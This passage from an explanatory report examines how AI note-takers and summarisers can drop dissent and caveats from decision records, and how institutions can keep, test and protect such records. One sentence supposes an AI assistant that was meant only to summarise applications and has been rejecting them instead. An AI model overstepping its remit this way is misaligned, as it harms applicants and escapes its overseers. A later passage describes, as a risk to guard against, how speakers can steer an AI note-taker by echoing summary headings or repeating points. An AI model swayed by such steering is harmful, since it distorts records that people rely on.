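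It also points to a likely cause. Of the respondents, 47 per cent said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and some mentioned an "Orwellian feeling" or colleagues who became depressed. An employee who expects a candid note about a mistake to appear in an appraisal has a good reason not to write it. An institution that wants such notes should keep them out of appraisals and compare a sample of entries with system logs that employees can't edit.

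### What AI note-takers change

The Fed's transcripts began as an aid for the people writing the minutes and were later published. AI note-takers now make such transcripts routine. A human clerk writes down perhaps a tenth of what people say, but an AI tool can turn all of it into searchable text, including jokes, guesses and remarks made as people leave. The transcript may stay on the supplier's computers after the committee has approved its minutes.

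This worries lawyers because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, including stored transcripts. Corporate lawyers therefore commonly advise boards to keep minutes short, recording who attended, what the board considered, what it decided and enough of the reasons to show that it took care. For the same reason, many advise against automatically transcribing sensitive meetings. If an outside company's tool records a discussion with the board's lawyer, the board may also find it harder to argue that the advice is confidential.

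Hindsight bias makes the lawyers' case stronger. Suppose a member of the supplier committee sensibly asks, "What if this company goes under?", and colleagues discuss it for ten minutes and decide that the risk is small. If the company later goes bankrupt, an opposing lawyer can quote the question as proof that the committee knew what was coming. Members who have seen this happen may stop asking such questions, which would make both their decisions and their records worse.

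But very sparse minutes can harm the people they are supposed to protect. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The minutes contained no sign that the board had regularly discussed food safety. Earlier that year the same court held that an investor in the software company Palantir could obtain emails because the company had done formal business by email instead of documenting it in the traditional way. A board that keeps few formal records may therefore have to hand over informal ones.

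Dissenters have their own legal reason to want a record. Many American states follow a model law that presumes a director who attended a meeting agreed with its decisions, unless the minutes record a dissent or abstention or the director promptly gives written notice of one. The lawyers' argument, though strong against storing a full transcript, is therefore much weaker against a short, considered statement of who disagreed and why.

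Overseers need to know more than the result of a vote. The University of Texas paper *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in interest rates passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have a weak effect. Someone who sees 12 votes for the same rate can't tell whether 12 people judged the matter or one person did. If the judge in the humanities grants case had seen only a brief official summary, the people who lost their grants would have had much less to challenge.

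AI note-takers also give speakers a new way to influence the record. Evron and Schneier (2025) warn in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* that people may start to address the software instead of their colleagues. A speaker can use phrases that match the headings in a typical summary, such as "key takeaway", repeat a point, or make it at the start of the meeting, which models tend to give more weight to. Someone could say, "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun."

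In the supplier committee, a supporter of the contract might open with "The key takeaway is that this is the lowest bid." Half an hour later, a doubter might say, "I'm still a bit uneasy about those accounts." An AI summary is more likely to include the first remark, although the second may matter more. Evron and Schneier cite research on how summarising models weigh text, but they give no figures on how often people exploit this in real meetings.

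Some proposed defences against manipulation could make matters worse for dissenters. Giving more weight to speakers with important roles would favour the chair over a junior analyst, and prioritising consensus would work against a lone dissenter. Labelling each passage with its speaker is safer. Better still, the dissenter can write the entry before the vote, so that it doesn't depend on what the software extracts. This isn't manipulation, because colleagues can read the entry and reply to it.

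### Matching each part of the record to its readers

Institutions have found several ways to give people some protection without hiding everything.

| Choice | Example | Whom or what it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The Fed publishes transcripts after five years | Members, from immediate public reaction | People affected by the decision can't use the record in time |
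| Separate debate and decision | The Bank of England publishes a transcript of its decision meeting after eight years, but not of the freer debate before it | Half-formed ideas | Outsiders may never learn what changed someone's mind |
| Unattributed views | The Fed's minutes, published after three weeks, refer to "a few participants" | Individual speakers | Readers can't tell who had relevant expertise |
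| Access for an inspector | US accident investigators can listen to cockpit recordings but may not publish the audio | The crew's privacy | The public must trust the investigators' account |
| Protected reporting | Pilots report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names | The person reporting | Later readers can't question the person who reported the problem |

A delay protects people only if it lasts longer than their reasons for caution. Regional Fed presidents serve renewable five-year terms, and governors can serve for 14 years, so many members are still building careers when their words are published. The European Central Bank withholds its full minutes for 30 years, which protects members much more but makes the minutes useful mainly to historians. For a single decision, it may be better to time the release to the date set for checking the forecast. The panel's private notes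 could stay sealed until December, when members will know whether the programme worked, and then go to the reviewers.

Leaving out names works best in large groups. In a committee of five, colleagues will guess who "one member" is, and outsiders may too. Omitting names can also hide a dissenter's expertise, as the public paper on Iraq did. Where several members share that expertise, stating it without a name is a reasonable compromise. The Fed's minutes don't name speakers in the general discussion, but they do name members who formally dissent, and give their reasons.

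Inspector access suits material that is revealing but easy to misuse. American investigators can publish only the parts of a cockpit transcript that are relevant to an accident, so the public can learn what the pilots said about a failing engine without hearing their last moments. Similarly, an institution could let an auditor read its full deliberations and publish only the findings. The auditor must be able to choose which files to open, because managers could leave out embarrassing ones.

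Protected reporting addresses a different problem, people's tendency to hide mistakes when admitting them brings punishment. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976, so pilots report to an agency that, unlike the FAA, can't penalise them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although crimes and accidents don't qualify. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often a problem occurs.

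A similar channel would suit an employee who discovers that someone altered the minutes, or that an AI assistant meant only to summarise applications has been rejecting them. It would work poorly for ordinary dissent, which needs to be kept with the decision and usually needs to include the dissenter's name.

The five-member panel could combine these methods, although nobody has tested the combination:

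- Overseers and people affected by the decision can read the decision record at once, including the short dissent and the reply.
- Reviewers receive the members' private estimates on the date set for checking the forecast. An inspector can open them earlier.
- Reviewers and the inspector can read the log of the AI's advice from the start. A model has no career to protect, so the only reason for delay is confidential material in the prompts.
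- The clerk deletes any full transcript on a fixed date after members approve the minutes, unless the law or an expected lawsuit requires the panel to keep it.

Members need to know these rules before they write or speak, and the chair shouldn't promise more than the institution can deliver. The Fed's members had spoken freely for years, believing that no verbatim record survived, and political pressure then led to the publication of those discussions. The chair could honestly promise that the notes will stay sealed until December unless a court or the legislature obtains them first.

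## Using AI to summarise a deliberation without losing the minority

An AI tool will often write the first draft of the panel's decision summary. When it reduces an hour's discussion to 150 words, it can lose the dissent in several ways.

The tool has to choose which points to include. If it picks those that came up most often, it will include the pilot's success, which four members mentioned, and omit the lack of experienced staff, which one member mentioned once. The tool also merges similar statements. "I would refuse" and "I'd approve, but let's keep an eye on staffing" may become "members discussed staffing", which no longer shows that anyone voted no. Rewording can remove hedges, so that "training will probably close most of the gap" becomes "training will close the gap" and appears to settle the objection. Finally, readers of the summary, including AI systems that review the decision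 a year later, may give extra weight to points that many people made.

### How well summaries represent minority opinions

In October 2025, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions that Americans wrote in response to ten questions on topics such as tariffs and tipping. Five AI models produced 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view and then rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that view.

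The researchers checked whether AI models could do the rating instead of people. The models' ratings agreed only weakly with people's, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.4 (1 would be perfect agreement). So the researchers trained a small model on the human ratings and used it to grade summaries by 18 AI models. The small model's correlation with people's ratings was about 0.48.

To examine minority opinions, the study collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. It identified minority opinions in two ways, by asking people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans and by using software to find statements whose meaning was unusual among those on the same side or theme.

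| How the researchers identified the minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Unusual meaning | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The gap is how much worse the summaries represented minority opinions than the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.08 corresponds to about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale that people used. When the researchers split the opinions at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the larger gap.

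The two methods picked out groups of people that overlapped by less than 10 per cent. One person who was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data felt their view was unusual, although many others had written much the same. Another gave a rare answer, that they used AI to help brew kombucha, but didn't feel part of a minority. The researchers suggest that summaries neglect the first kind of opinion because people express it tentatively, and the second because models concentrate on common themes. A committee member's dissent could easily be both tentative and uncommon, so a summary could neglect it for both reasons.

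These gaps are modest, but they are averages, so they could mean that every minority opinion was covered slightly less well or that a few were left out completely. That difference is crucial for a decision record. The grading model may also be worse at spotting an unusual view in a summary, which would exaggerate the gaps. Summarising the opinions of 1,000 strangers is also harder than summarising those of five colleagues.

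AI summaries may drop some kinds of argument more often than others. *DOCKET* (2026) compared people's comments on proposed US regulations with comments written by AI models. About 60 per cent of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16 per cent of people's, and almost none drew on personal experience. The models were writing comments, not summarising them, but *DOCKET* predicts that summaries will show the same bias. If so, a dissent based on what a member saw at a pilot site is more likely to be left out than one that cites a rule.

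An institution also has to decide how much space a minority should get. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of news summaries, distinguishes equal coverage from coverage in proportion to each side's share of the sources. In a 150-word summary of the panel's 4–1 vote, equal coverage would give the dissenter 75 words and make the panel look evenly split. Proportional coverage would give the dissenter 30 words, which is enough, but a lone dissenter on a council of 40 would get fewer than four. *WARP* (2026) describes another standard that requires every distinct view to appear, even if a rare one gets more than its share of space. This standard suits a decision record best, provided the summary also gives the vote.

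### How caveats get lost

A dissenter who thinks others are too confident in a decision relies on qualifiers such as "probably" and "in this trial". In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with their scientific source texts. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, such as a result about the patients in a trial restated as a claim about patients in general, or a finding restated as a recommendation. One model took a result about two doses of a diabetes drug, tested on young people for 26 weeks, and called the drug effective and safe for young people with the disease.

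Three of the ten models broadened conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in those by medical experts. But the Claude models' summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals, so broadening isn't inevitable.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested newer models on single sentences. They had an AI judge compare how certain each sentence sounded before and after rewriting, and checked that its judgements matched the average human opinion at least as well as a typical person's did.

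| Writer | Science findings rewritten as news: certainty changed | Radiology findings paraphrased: certainty changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 19% |
| Human journalists | 24% | – |

The journalists' figure is only a rough comparison, because they had more context and different aims. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, although GPT-5.4 did the opposite when it wrote news. Changes were less common when models worked on whole documents, affecting 15 to 25 per cent of claims in academic abstracts and 2 to 5 per cent of sentences in radiology reports. In the abstracts, every model raised certainty at least three times as often as it lowered it.

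The damage can build up when one summary becomes the source of the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. Minutes often pass through a similar chain, from briefing to board paper to press release. Human summaries have the same problem. Thelwall's *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, outside the social sciences and humanities, papers tend to make stronger claims in their abstracts than in their discussion sections. Each new version should therefore start from the full record, because a summary of a summary cannot restore doubts the first one left out, such as those missing from the public version of the Iraq estimate.

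Simple fixes have given conflicting results. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty. This reduced changes in certainty from 64 to 42 per cent in news and from 51 to 40 per cent in paraphrases, and made increases and decreases about equally common. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the text is, helped in the first study and hurt in the second. The studies measured different faults, so both results may be right, but an institution can't pick a setting from the literature and assume it works.

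*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that when AI shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, it mainly removed conversational hedges and kept more of the formal ones. If the same happens with committee transcripts, "I'm still a bit uneasy about those accounts" is more likely to disappear than "the accounts leave material uncertainty about solvency". This is another reason for members to write down their doubts before they speak.

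### Why rare or relevant facts are not enough

A summary that keeps every hedge can still mislead if it includes the wrong facts. Since 1985, psychologists have studied a related problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group chooses between options and each member has some facts that everyone shares and some that no one else has. In the classic version, the shared facts favour a poor option, but combining the private facts shows that another is better. Groups often choose badly because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

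This suggests telling an AI note-taker to keep whatever the fewest people said. That rule works extremely well on HiddenBench, an existing set of hidden-profile tasks for AI in which the rare facts are always the useful ones. A small model, Qwen, chose correctly 91 per cent of the time when its notes contained only the private facts, and 6 per cent of the time when they contained only the shared ones. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, October 2026) introduced CrossProfile, a test in which the rare facts are not always the useful ones.

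In one of its 60 scenarios, a hospital must choose a scanner supplier by price, electrical safety and speed of repairs, all equally important. There are twelve facts:

- Five support the right answer, Ostrava Clinical. For example, its price is about 8 per cent below the other bids, and its main rival took nine days to answer urgent repair calls.
- Three are decoys, which are true and on topic but favour the rival. For example, the rival has passed every electrical safety inspection.
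- Four are irrelevant, such as a magazine's criticism of Ostrava's logo.

Each fact adds a point to an option or takes one away. Ostrava has three facts in its favour and one against, so it scores 2. The rival has two for and two against, so it scores 0. The third bidder also scores 0.

The researchers then varied which members knew each fact but kept the wording the same. For each of the three groups of facts, either all four members knew every fact or each fact was private to one member. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each scenario and 480 tasks in total. AI agents stated all their facts in a scripted discussion, a rule cut the record to about 60 per cent of its full length, and a model made the choice using what was left. The table gives the percentage of correct choices by two small models, Qwen and Llama. Irrelevant facts were private in the last two columns.

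| What the notes kept | All versions | Supporting facts private, decoys shared | Supporting facts shared, decoys private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest facts first | 64 / 63 | 97 / 97 | 22 / 18 |
| Relevant facts first | 73 / 75 | 74 / 77 | 67 / 78 |
| First-mentioned facts first | 61 / 62 | 26 / 31 | 96 / 96 |
| Random facts | 65 / 63 | 54 / 62 | 76 / 72 |
| An AI-written summary | 72 / 59 | 56 / 51 | 91 / 71 |
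| Every fact, with no cut | 73 / 73 | 54 / 56 | 91 / 85 |

Keeping the rarest facts works almost every time in the classic case, where the misleading facts are the common ones, but it does badly when only one member holds each misleading fact. On average, it does no better than choosing facts at random. Keeping the relevant facts does better on average, but it also keeps the misleading facts, which are relevant by definition. Even when the researchers supplied perfect relevance labels, keeping the relevant facts scored 23 to 31 points below keeping the rarest ones in the classic case.

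The balance of facts in the notes predicted the models' choice much better than the rule used to select those facts. The models chose correctly only 10 to 14 per cent of the time when the facts in the notes favoured the rival by two points, about 76 per cent when the facts favoured the right option by two, and 96 per cent when the facts favoured it by four or more.

These results count against letting a tool choose which facts to drop. No rule can preserve the right balance unless the answer is known in advance. A committee whose decision depended on a dozen facts can list them all on one page, for and against each option, and ask the AI to shorten only the surrounding prose.

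### When names mislead an AI reader

Qwen and Llama chose correctly only about 55 per cent of the time in the classic case, even when given every fact. Each line began with tags naming the members who had stated the fact, and much of the error came from the models giving extra weight to facts with several names. Removing the tags raised accuracy by 14 points for Qwen, 13 for Llama and 24 for a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which went from 73 to 97 per cent. Attaching the same tags to facts at random, without changing the order of the lines, raised accuracy by 13 points for both Qwen and Llama.

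Human groups also tend to give more weight to facts that more of their members know, which psychologists call the common-knowledge effect. This isn't always a mistake, since removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points when the widely held facts were the useful ones. In CrossProfile, four names on a fact meant only that the researchers had given it to four agents. In a real committee, four names might mean that four members had checked the fact separately, or that all four had read the same AI report.

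People need names in a decision record to hold anyone responsible, to see who had relevant expertise and to ask a dissenter what they meant. But an AI reader may treat each name attached to a fact as further evidence for it. The institution can keep the full attribution in the record and give an AI reviewer a copy in which each fact appears once, without names. It can then run the review again with the names. If the verdict changes, a person should check whether those who agreed had separate sources. The record can make this easier by stating where each belief came from, as in "four members, all relying on the pilot report". Nobody has tested whether that wording stops AI models from treating the names as extra evidence.

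CrossProfile's models were small or mid-sized. Qwen and Llama have 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the lighter of its developer's two models in the study. The heavier one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was tested on half the scenarios and was equally sensitive to who held the decoys when the notes kept the rarest facts. It wasn't included in the test without tags. On the scenarios used for all four models, accuracy was 18 points higher for Qwen when the supporting facts were shared instead of private, but only 6 or 7 points higher for the DeepSeek models. Stronger models may therefore be less easily misled by names, and an institution should check the one it uses.

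Imel and colleagues also let AI agents discuss the HiddenBench tasks without a script. The table shows how often a model then chose correctly.

| What the deciding model saw | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 22% | 34% | 26% |
| No notes | 34% | 37% | 36% |
| Every fact | 70% | 62% | 90% |

Providing the full transcript led to worse results than providing none, although Llama's difference is small enough to be chance. The agents had hardly mentioned their private facts (a crude text search found fewer than 3 per cent stated in full), so the transcript contained mostly the misleading shared facts and the opinions based on them. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another experiment with AI agents, whose positions converged over several rounds while the number of facts in their discussion fell.

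A summary cannot recover a fact that nobody stated. Asking the agents to state their evidence before making a recommendation raised the accuracy of decisions based on Llama's transcripts from 31 to 56 per cent, but made no detectable difference for Qwen. People may respond differently from either model. Imel and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI facilitator led human groups to share more information without improving their decisions. Still, the panel's rule that members write down their reasons before the discussion at least puts the staffing problem in the file, even if nobody raises it in the meeting.

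### Extracting positions before writing

One way to protect disagreement is to work out who holds which position before any AI writes a sentence. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried this on film reviews in January 2026. Their system works in three steps:

1. A model reads each review and notes whether the critic liked or disliked seven aspects of the film, such as the plot and the acting.
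2. A formula combines these judgements by choosing the overall verdict that disagrees least with all the critics together.
3. A model turns the combined verdict into prose. It never sees the reviews, so it has no chance to decide whose opinion counts.

The method helped weak models most. An AI judge scored the summaries from 0 to 10 on how clearly they showed disagreement. The smallest Llama model scored 1.2 when it worked directly from the reviews, often because it failed to produce a summary at all, and 6.4 with the new method. Qwen's larger model improved only from 6.4 to 6.7. GPT-5 scored 6.7 when it combined the reviews itself and 5.4 in a version that merged the judgements first. The researchers read the summaries for 50 films and broadly agreed with the AI judge. However, such judges agreed only weakly with people on DeliberationBank, so small differences in score mean little.

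The formula in the second step would be a poor choice for a decision record. Suppose four critics like the plot and one dislikes it. A verdict of "good plot" contradicts one critic and "bad plot" contradicts four, so the formula picks "good plot" and the summary omits the fifth critic's view. Disagreement leaves a trace only when there is a tie. The summary can report that a film has fine acting and a weak script, but not that critics were divided about the script. If the method were applied to the panel's vote, it would report approval.

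A committee should therefore borrow the extraction and leave out the merging. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) takes a related approach, sorting opinions by topic and tone and choosing a balanced sample before a model writes, but it leaves minority viewpoints to future work. With only a few members there is no need for a sample. The panel can list every position:

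| Position | Held by | Reason | Based on | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve; chance of failure 0.10 to 0.15 | Four members, named | The pilot met its targets | The pilot report, for all four | Notes 1 to 4 |
| Refuse; chance of failure 0.60 | One member, named | The new sites lack experienced staff | The staffing plan | Note 5; minute 34 of the recording |

The whole procedure then has four steps.

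1. *Extract the positions.* The AI lists each distinct position with its reason, its degree of confidence and a link to the note or the moment in the recording. It may group people who hold the same view for the same reason, but it may not average different views.
2. *Have each dissenter approve their own entry.* The dissenter checks the wording, the number and the link, and can replace the AI's text with their own.
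3. *Write the summary last.* The AI works from the approved list and doesn't see the transcript. The clerk then checks that each dissent is beside the decision.
4. *Test the tool.* Before relying on it, and again whenever the model or the instructions change, the institution measures how many dissents survive.

The links and the approval matter because AI tools can attribute words to the wrong person. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026) used AI to process more than 25,000 city council meetings in California. The AI's vote counts agreed well with those of people who checked seven meetings. But when the AI and a human checker both named a speaker, the surnames matched exactly only 74 per cent of the time. Most mismatches occurred because the AI had attached a name to someone else's words. A panel of five is easier to follow than a public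 meeting, but one wrong name could still make the record show the programme's strongest supporter as its only critic.

There is also a reason to let dissenters control how their views are worded. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways for AI to help junior group members who disagreed with the rest. In one, the AI offered its own counterarguments, which left juniors more satisfied and less marginalised. In the other, it also paraphrased a junior's private message and posted the paraphrase to the group. The first appeared safer, partly because the AI wasn't restating anyone's view. An AI-written entry in a decision record does restate someone's view, so that person should see the entry before anyone else does.

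Writing the summary from the approved list also gives speakers less opportunity to tailor their remarks to the note-taker. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies one form of this risk, in which people write text to steer AI-drafted consensus statements. The procedure takes perhaps a few minutes for each dissenter, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### Measuring how many dissents survive

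None of these studies measured how often a committee's own tool leaves out a dissent altogether, which is what the committee most needs to know. The committee can find out by adding dissents to practice transcripts, made from mock meetings or altered copies of old transcripts, and counting how many are missing from the tool's summaries. It must keep this practice material out of the real files, where an invented objection would be a false record.

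Someone who doesn't operate the tool writes 20 dissents and puts each in a separate transcript. They should vary in the ways that seem to matter: how blunt they are, how early they appear, whether they come from the most senior person or the most junior, and whether they oppose the decision or only the confidence placed in it. Several should be mistaken, because the tool is meant to report dissent, not judge it. The AI then summarises each transcript under the usual instructions and word limit.

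People who haven't seen the transcripts read the summaries and write down any disagreement they find. A dissent counts as recognisable if a reader can state what the dissenter disputed and why. "Some concerns were raised" doesn't count. People should do this marking, because an AI judge may miss the same things as the AI that wrote the summary. The dissent survival rate is

survival rate = recognisable dissents ÷ planted dissents

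If readers recognise 13 of the 20, the rate is 13 ÷ 20 = 65 per cent. Twenty is a small number, so the result is uncertain. A standard formula for the 95 per cent range of a proportion *p* from *n* trials, called the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Result | Survival rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
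| 130 of 200 | 65% | 58% to 71% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

A test with 20 dissents can therefore expose a bad tool, but even a tool that kept all 20 might still lose one dissent in seven over the long run. The range also depends on the practice transcripts resembling the committee's real meetings. Planted dissents may be clearer than real ones, which would make the tool look better than it is.

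The committee can learn more from looking at the seven lost dissents than from the survival percentage. If nine of ten blunt dissents survived but only four of ten hedged ones, the tool is probably dropping doubts that members voice tentatively, and the committee can ask members to put their doubts in writing. If most of the losses come late in the meeting, the committee can have each agenda item summarised separately. It should also test the tool on some transcripts that contain no dissent, because a tool that invents disagreement would score well on survival while adding objections to the record that nobody made.

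To compare two tools, the committee should give both the same 20 transcripts. Suppose the first tool keeps 13 dissents, and the second keeps those 13 and four more. If the tools were equally good, all four differences would favour the same tool by chance one time in eight, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the second tool is better. The committee could plant more dissents to get stronger evidence, or skip the comparison and paste each dissenter's approved sentence into the summary unchanged.

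## Keeping, correcting and protecting the record

If an AI summary leaves out the panel's dissent, the clerk can restore it from the transcript, but only if nobody has deleted the transcript. The US rules on deletion are older than AI note-takers, and the National Archives did not explain how they apply to AI material until August 2026.

### When AI material becomes a US federal record

US federal agencies must keep records that document their decisions, and may destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. They may discard other material at any time. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, sent to agencies on 21 August 2026, using an AI system doesn't in itself create a record. Whether AI material counts as a record depends on what staff do with it, such as whether they circulate it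 or rely on it in a decision.

| Material | Probably a record | Probably not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Staff save them in an agency system and circulate them or use them officially | One person keeps them for convenience |
| Outputs | Staff save them in an agency system and use them for official business | Nobody acts on them |
| Meeting summaries | Colleagues receive them, or they serve as the official record of the meeting | One person keeps them as a reminder |
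| Logs of employees' AI use | The agency extracts them for an investigation | They stay in the AI system |

This test can exclude evidence that a reviewer would want. If a clerk asks the AI adviser the same question five times and shows the panel only one answer, the panel never acts on the other four. Those four are probably not records, so the clerk can delete them, even though they may show how much the adviser's estimates varied.

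The memo also allows agencies to destroy "intermediary" records, which staff use to create later records, once the later records exist. This makes sense for a dictation recording that somebody has typed up, since the transcript contains the same words.

The schedule behind the memo, the Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), defines intermediary records more strictly. Such a record must exist for the "sole purpose" of creating a later one, and the agency must not need it to meet legal obligations or to "provide evidence of decision-making". Staff who still need the record for their work must keep it even after the later one exists. An official who reads only the memo's one-sentence definition could therefore delete too much. The department's own rule is to destroy electronic intermediary records when they are 180 days old, which gives people time to notice that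 something is missing from the minutes.

### A dissent that only the transcript contains

Suppose the five-member panel belongs to a federal agency. An AI tool records and transcribes the meeting, then drafts a summary. The clerk circulates the summary, and the members approve it as the minutes. In the transcript, one member says, "I put the chance of failure at 60 per cent, because the new sites lack experienced staff." The minutes record only that the panel discussed staffing and approved the programme.

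| Document | May the agency destroy it early? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved minutes | No | They are the official record of the meeting |
| Audio recording | Yes, once there is a full transcript | Why staff made it, and whether the transcript is complete |
| Transcript | No, while the minutes omit the dissent | It holds evidence of the decision that the minutes lack |
| AI's first draft of the summary | Yes, if nobody made substantive comments on it | Whether it contains anything the final version lacks |
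| Circulated draft on which the dissenter wrote "This omits my objection" | No | Colleagues received it, and the comment appears nowhere else |
| Dissenter's private notes | Yes, if the dissenter never shared them | Circulation and use |
| AI's estimate of 0.12 | No | The panel relied on it |

The transcript is the hardest case. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) gives recordings made to produce "detailed meeting minutes" as an example of intermediary records. Every example must meet the schedule's conditions, so this one doesn't automatically cover the transcript. The same page excludes early versions with comments that show how people reached a decision, if the final record lacks those comments. The reason for that exclusion applies equally well to a transcript, although a transcript isn't exactly an early version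 of the minutes.

The federal regulation *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (eCFR, 2009) requires agencies to keep working papers that staff circulated for official purposes if they contain unique information that helps explain a decision. When it is unclear whether something is a record, the agency must treat it as one.

Once the clerk adds the dissent and its reason to the minutes, the transcript no longer contains the only evidence of the objection, and the agency can probably delete it. If the only transcript came from one member's own AI assistant and that member used it just as a reminder, it would probably not be a record, and the member could delete it without checking it against the minutes.

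The memo leaves these judgements to each agency and contains no instruction for staff to compare a transcript with the minutes before deleting it. An agency can fill this gap by asking every member, not just the known dissenters, to check the minutes before the clerk deletes the transcript.

An institution can keep a record and still withhold it from outsiders. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) reports that the US housing department refused to release the AI prompts and answers it had used in making policy, saying they were part of its internal deliberations. As of September 2026, no court had published a ruling on whether the public can obtain officials' exchanges with chatbots.

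### Australian and European rules

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats all AI content that an agency creates or receives as a government record, so the only question is how long to keep it. Agencies must keep outputs that support important or risky decisions, and may need to keep the prompts as well. If an agency can't save prompts that its risk assessment calls for, it may have to reconsider using AI for the task.

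Australian agencies may delete draft AI transcripts of "routine low-level meetings" after members accept the minutes and staff file them. A vote on a programme with a serious chance of failure isn't routine, so an agency should probably keep the panel's transcript whether or not the minutes include the dissent. But a rule based on the type of meeting would let an agency delete a transcript containing an important objection if everyone had considered the meeting routine. The American test handles that case better because it depends on what the document contains. An institution writing its own policy can use both tests and keep the transcript if either requires it.

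When an agency files an AI transcript without human review, the Australian archives also require a label stating that AI generated the transcript and that nobody has confirmed its content. Later readers then know to check who said what.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, not the decision files of the institutions that use them. It requires "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and welfare, to log events automatically throughout their working lives. These logs are meant to help people detect risks, trace significant changes to the system and monitor how it performs. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

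These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union adopted an amendment that July postponing them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

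The logs will help show what a system did, but they may contain little about what people thought of it. For example, a log might show that a hiring system ranked an applicant fourth at 10:02 and that a manager rejected the applicant at 10:09, but it need not show that a second manager thought the ranking undervalued experience abroad. The Act requires more of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. Even this log need not include a verifier's doubts or an objection from a third colleague.

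Six months is also a short time for learning from a decision. In the imagined purchasing case, the supplier went bankrupt in month eleven. A tool that ranks suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but an institution that followed the same minimum could have deleted the log five months before needing it. Keeping the log until the institution has reviewed the outcome would be safer.

### How a tamper-evident log works

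Keeping a file is of little use if someone can rewrite it without leaving a trace. In the essay *What They Want to Hear*, former CIA analyst Curlee (2026) describes a briefing in Baghdad in March 2005. An hour before a call with the president, a general sat down at Curlee's laptop, changed "minimal progress" to "progress" and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. Anyone who later opened an ordinary file edited this way would see only the final version.

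A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, provided that someone logged the first version. It uses hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and a changed text almost certainly gives a different one. The program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, which links the entries in a chain.

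A toy version with three numbers from the panel's file shows the principle. Each hash comes from multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the number in the entry and keeping the last two digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so the chain starts from an agreed value, here 10.

- Entry 1, the dissenter's estimate of 60 per cent: 7 × 10 + 60 = 130, so the hash is 30.
- Entry 2, the AI's estimate of 12 per cent: 7 × 30 + 12 = 222, so the hash is 22.
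- Entry 3, the 4 votes for approval: 7 × 22 + 4 = 158, so the hash is 58.

A month later, someone changes the dissenter's 60 to 20.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dissenter's estimate | 30 | 90 |
| 2. AI's estimate | 22 | 42 |
| 3. Votes for approval | 58 | 98 |

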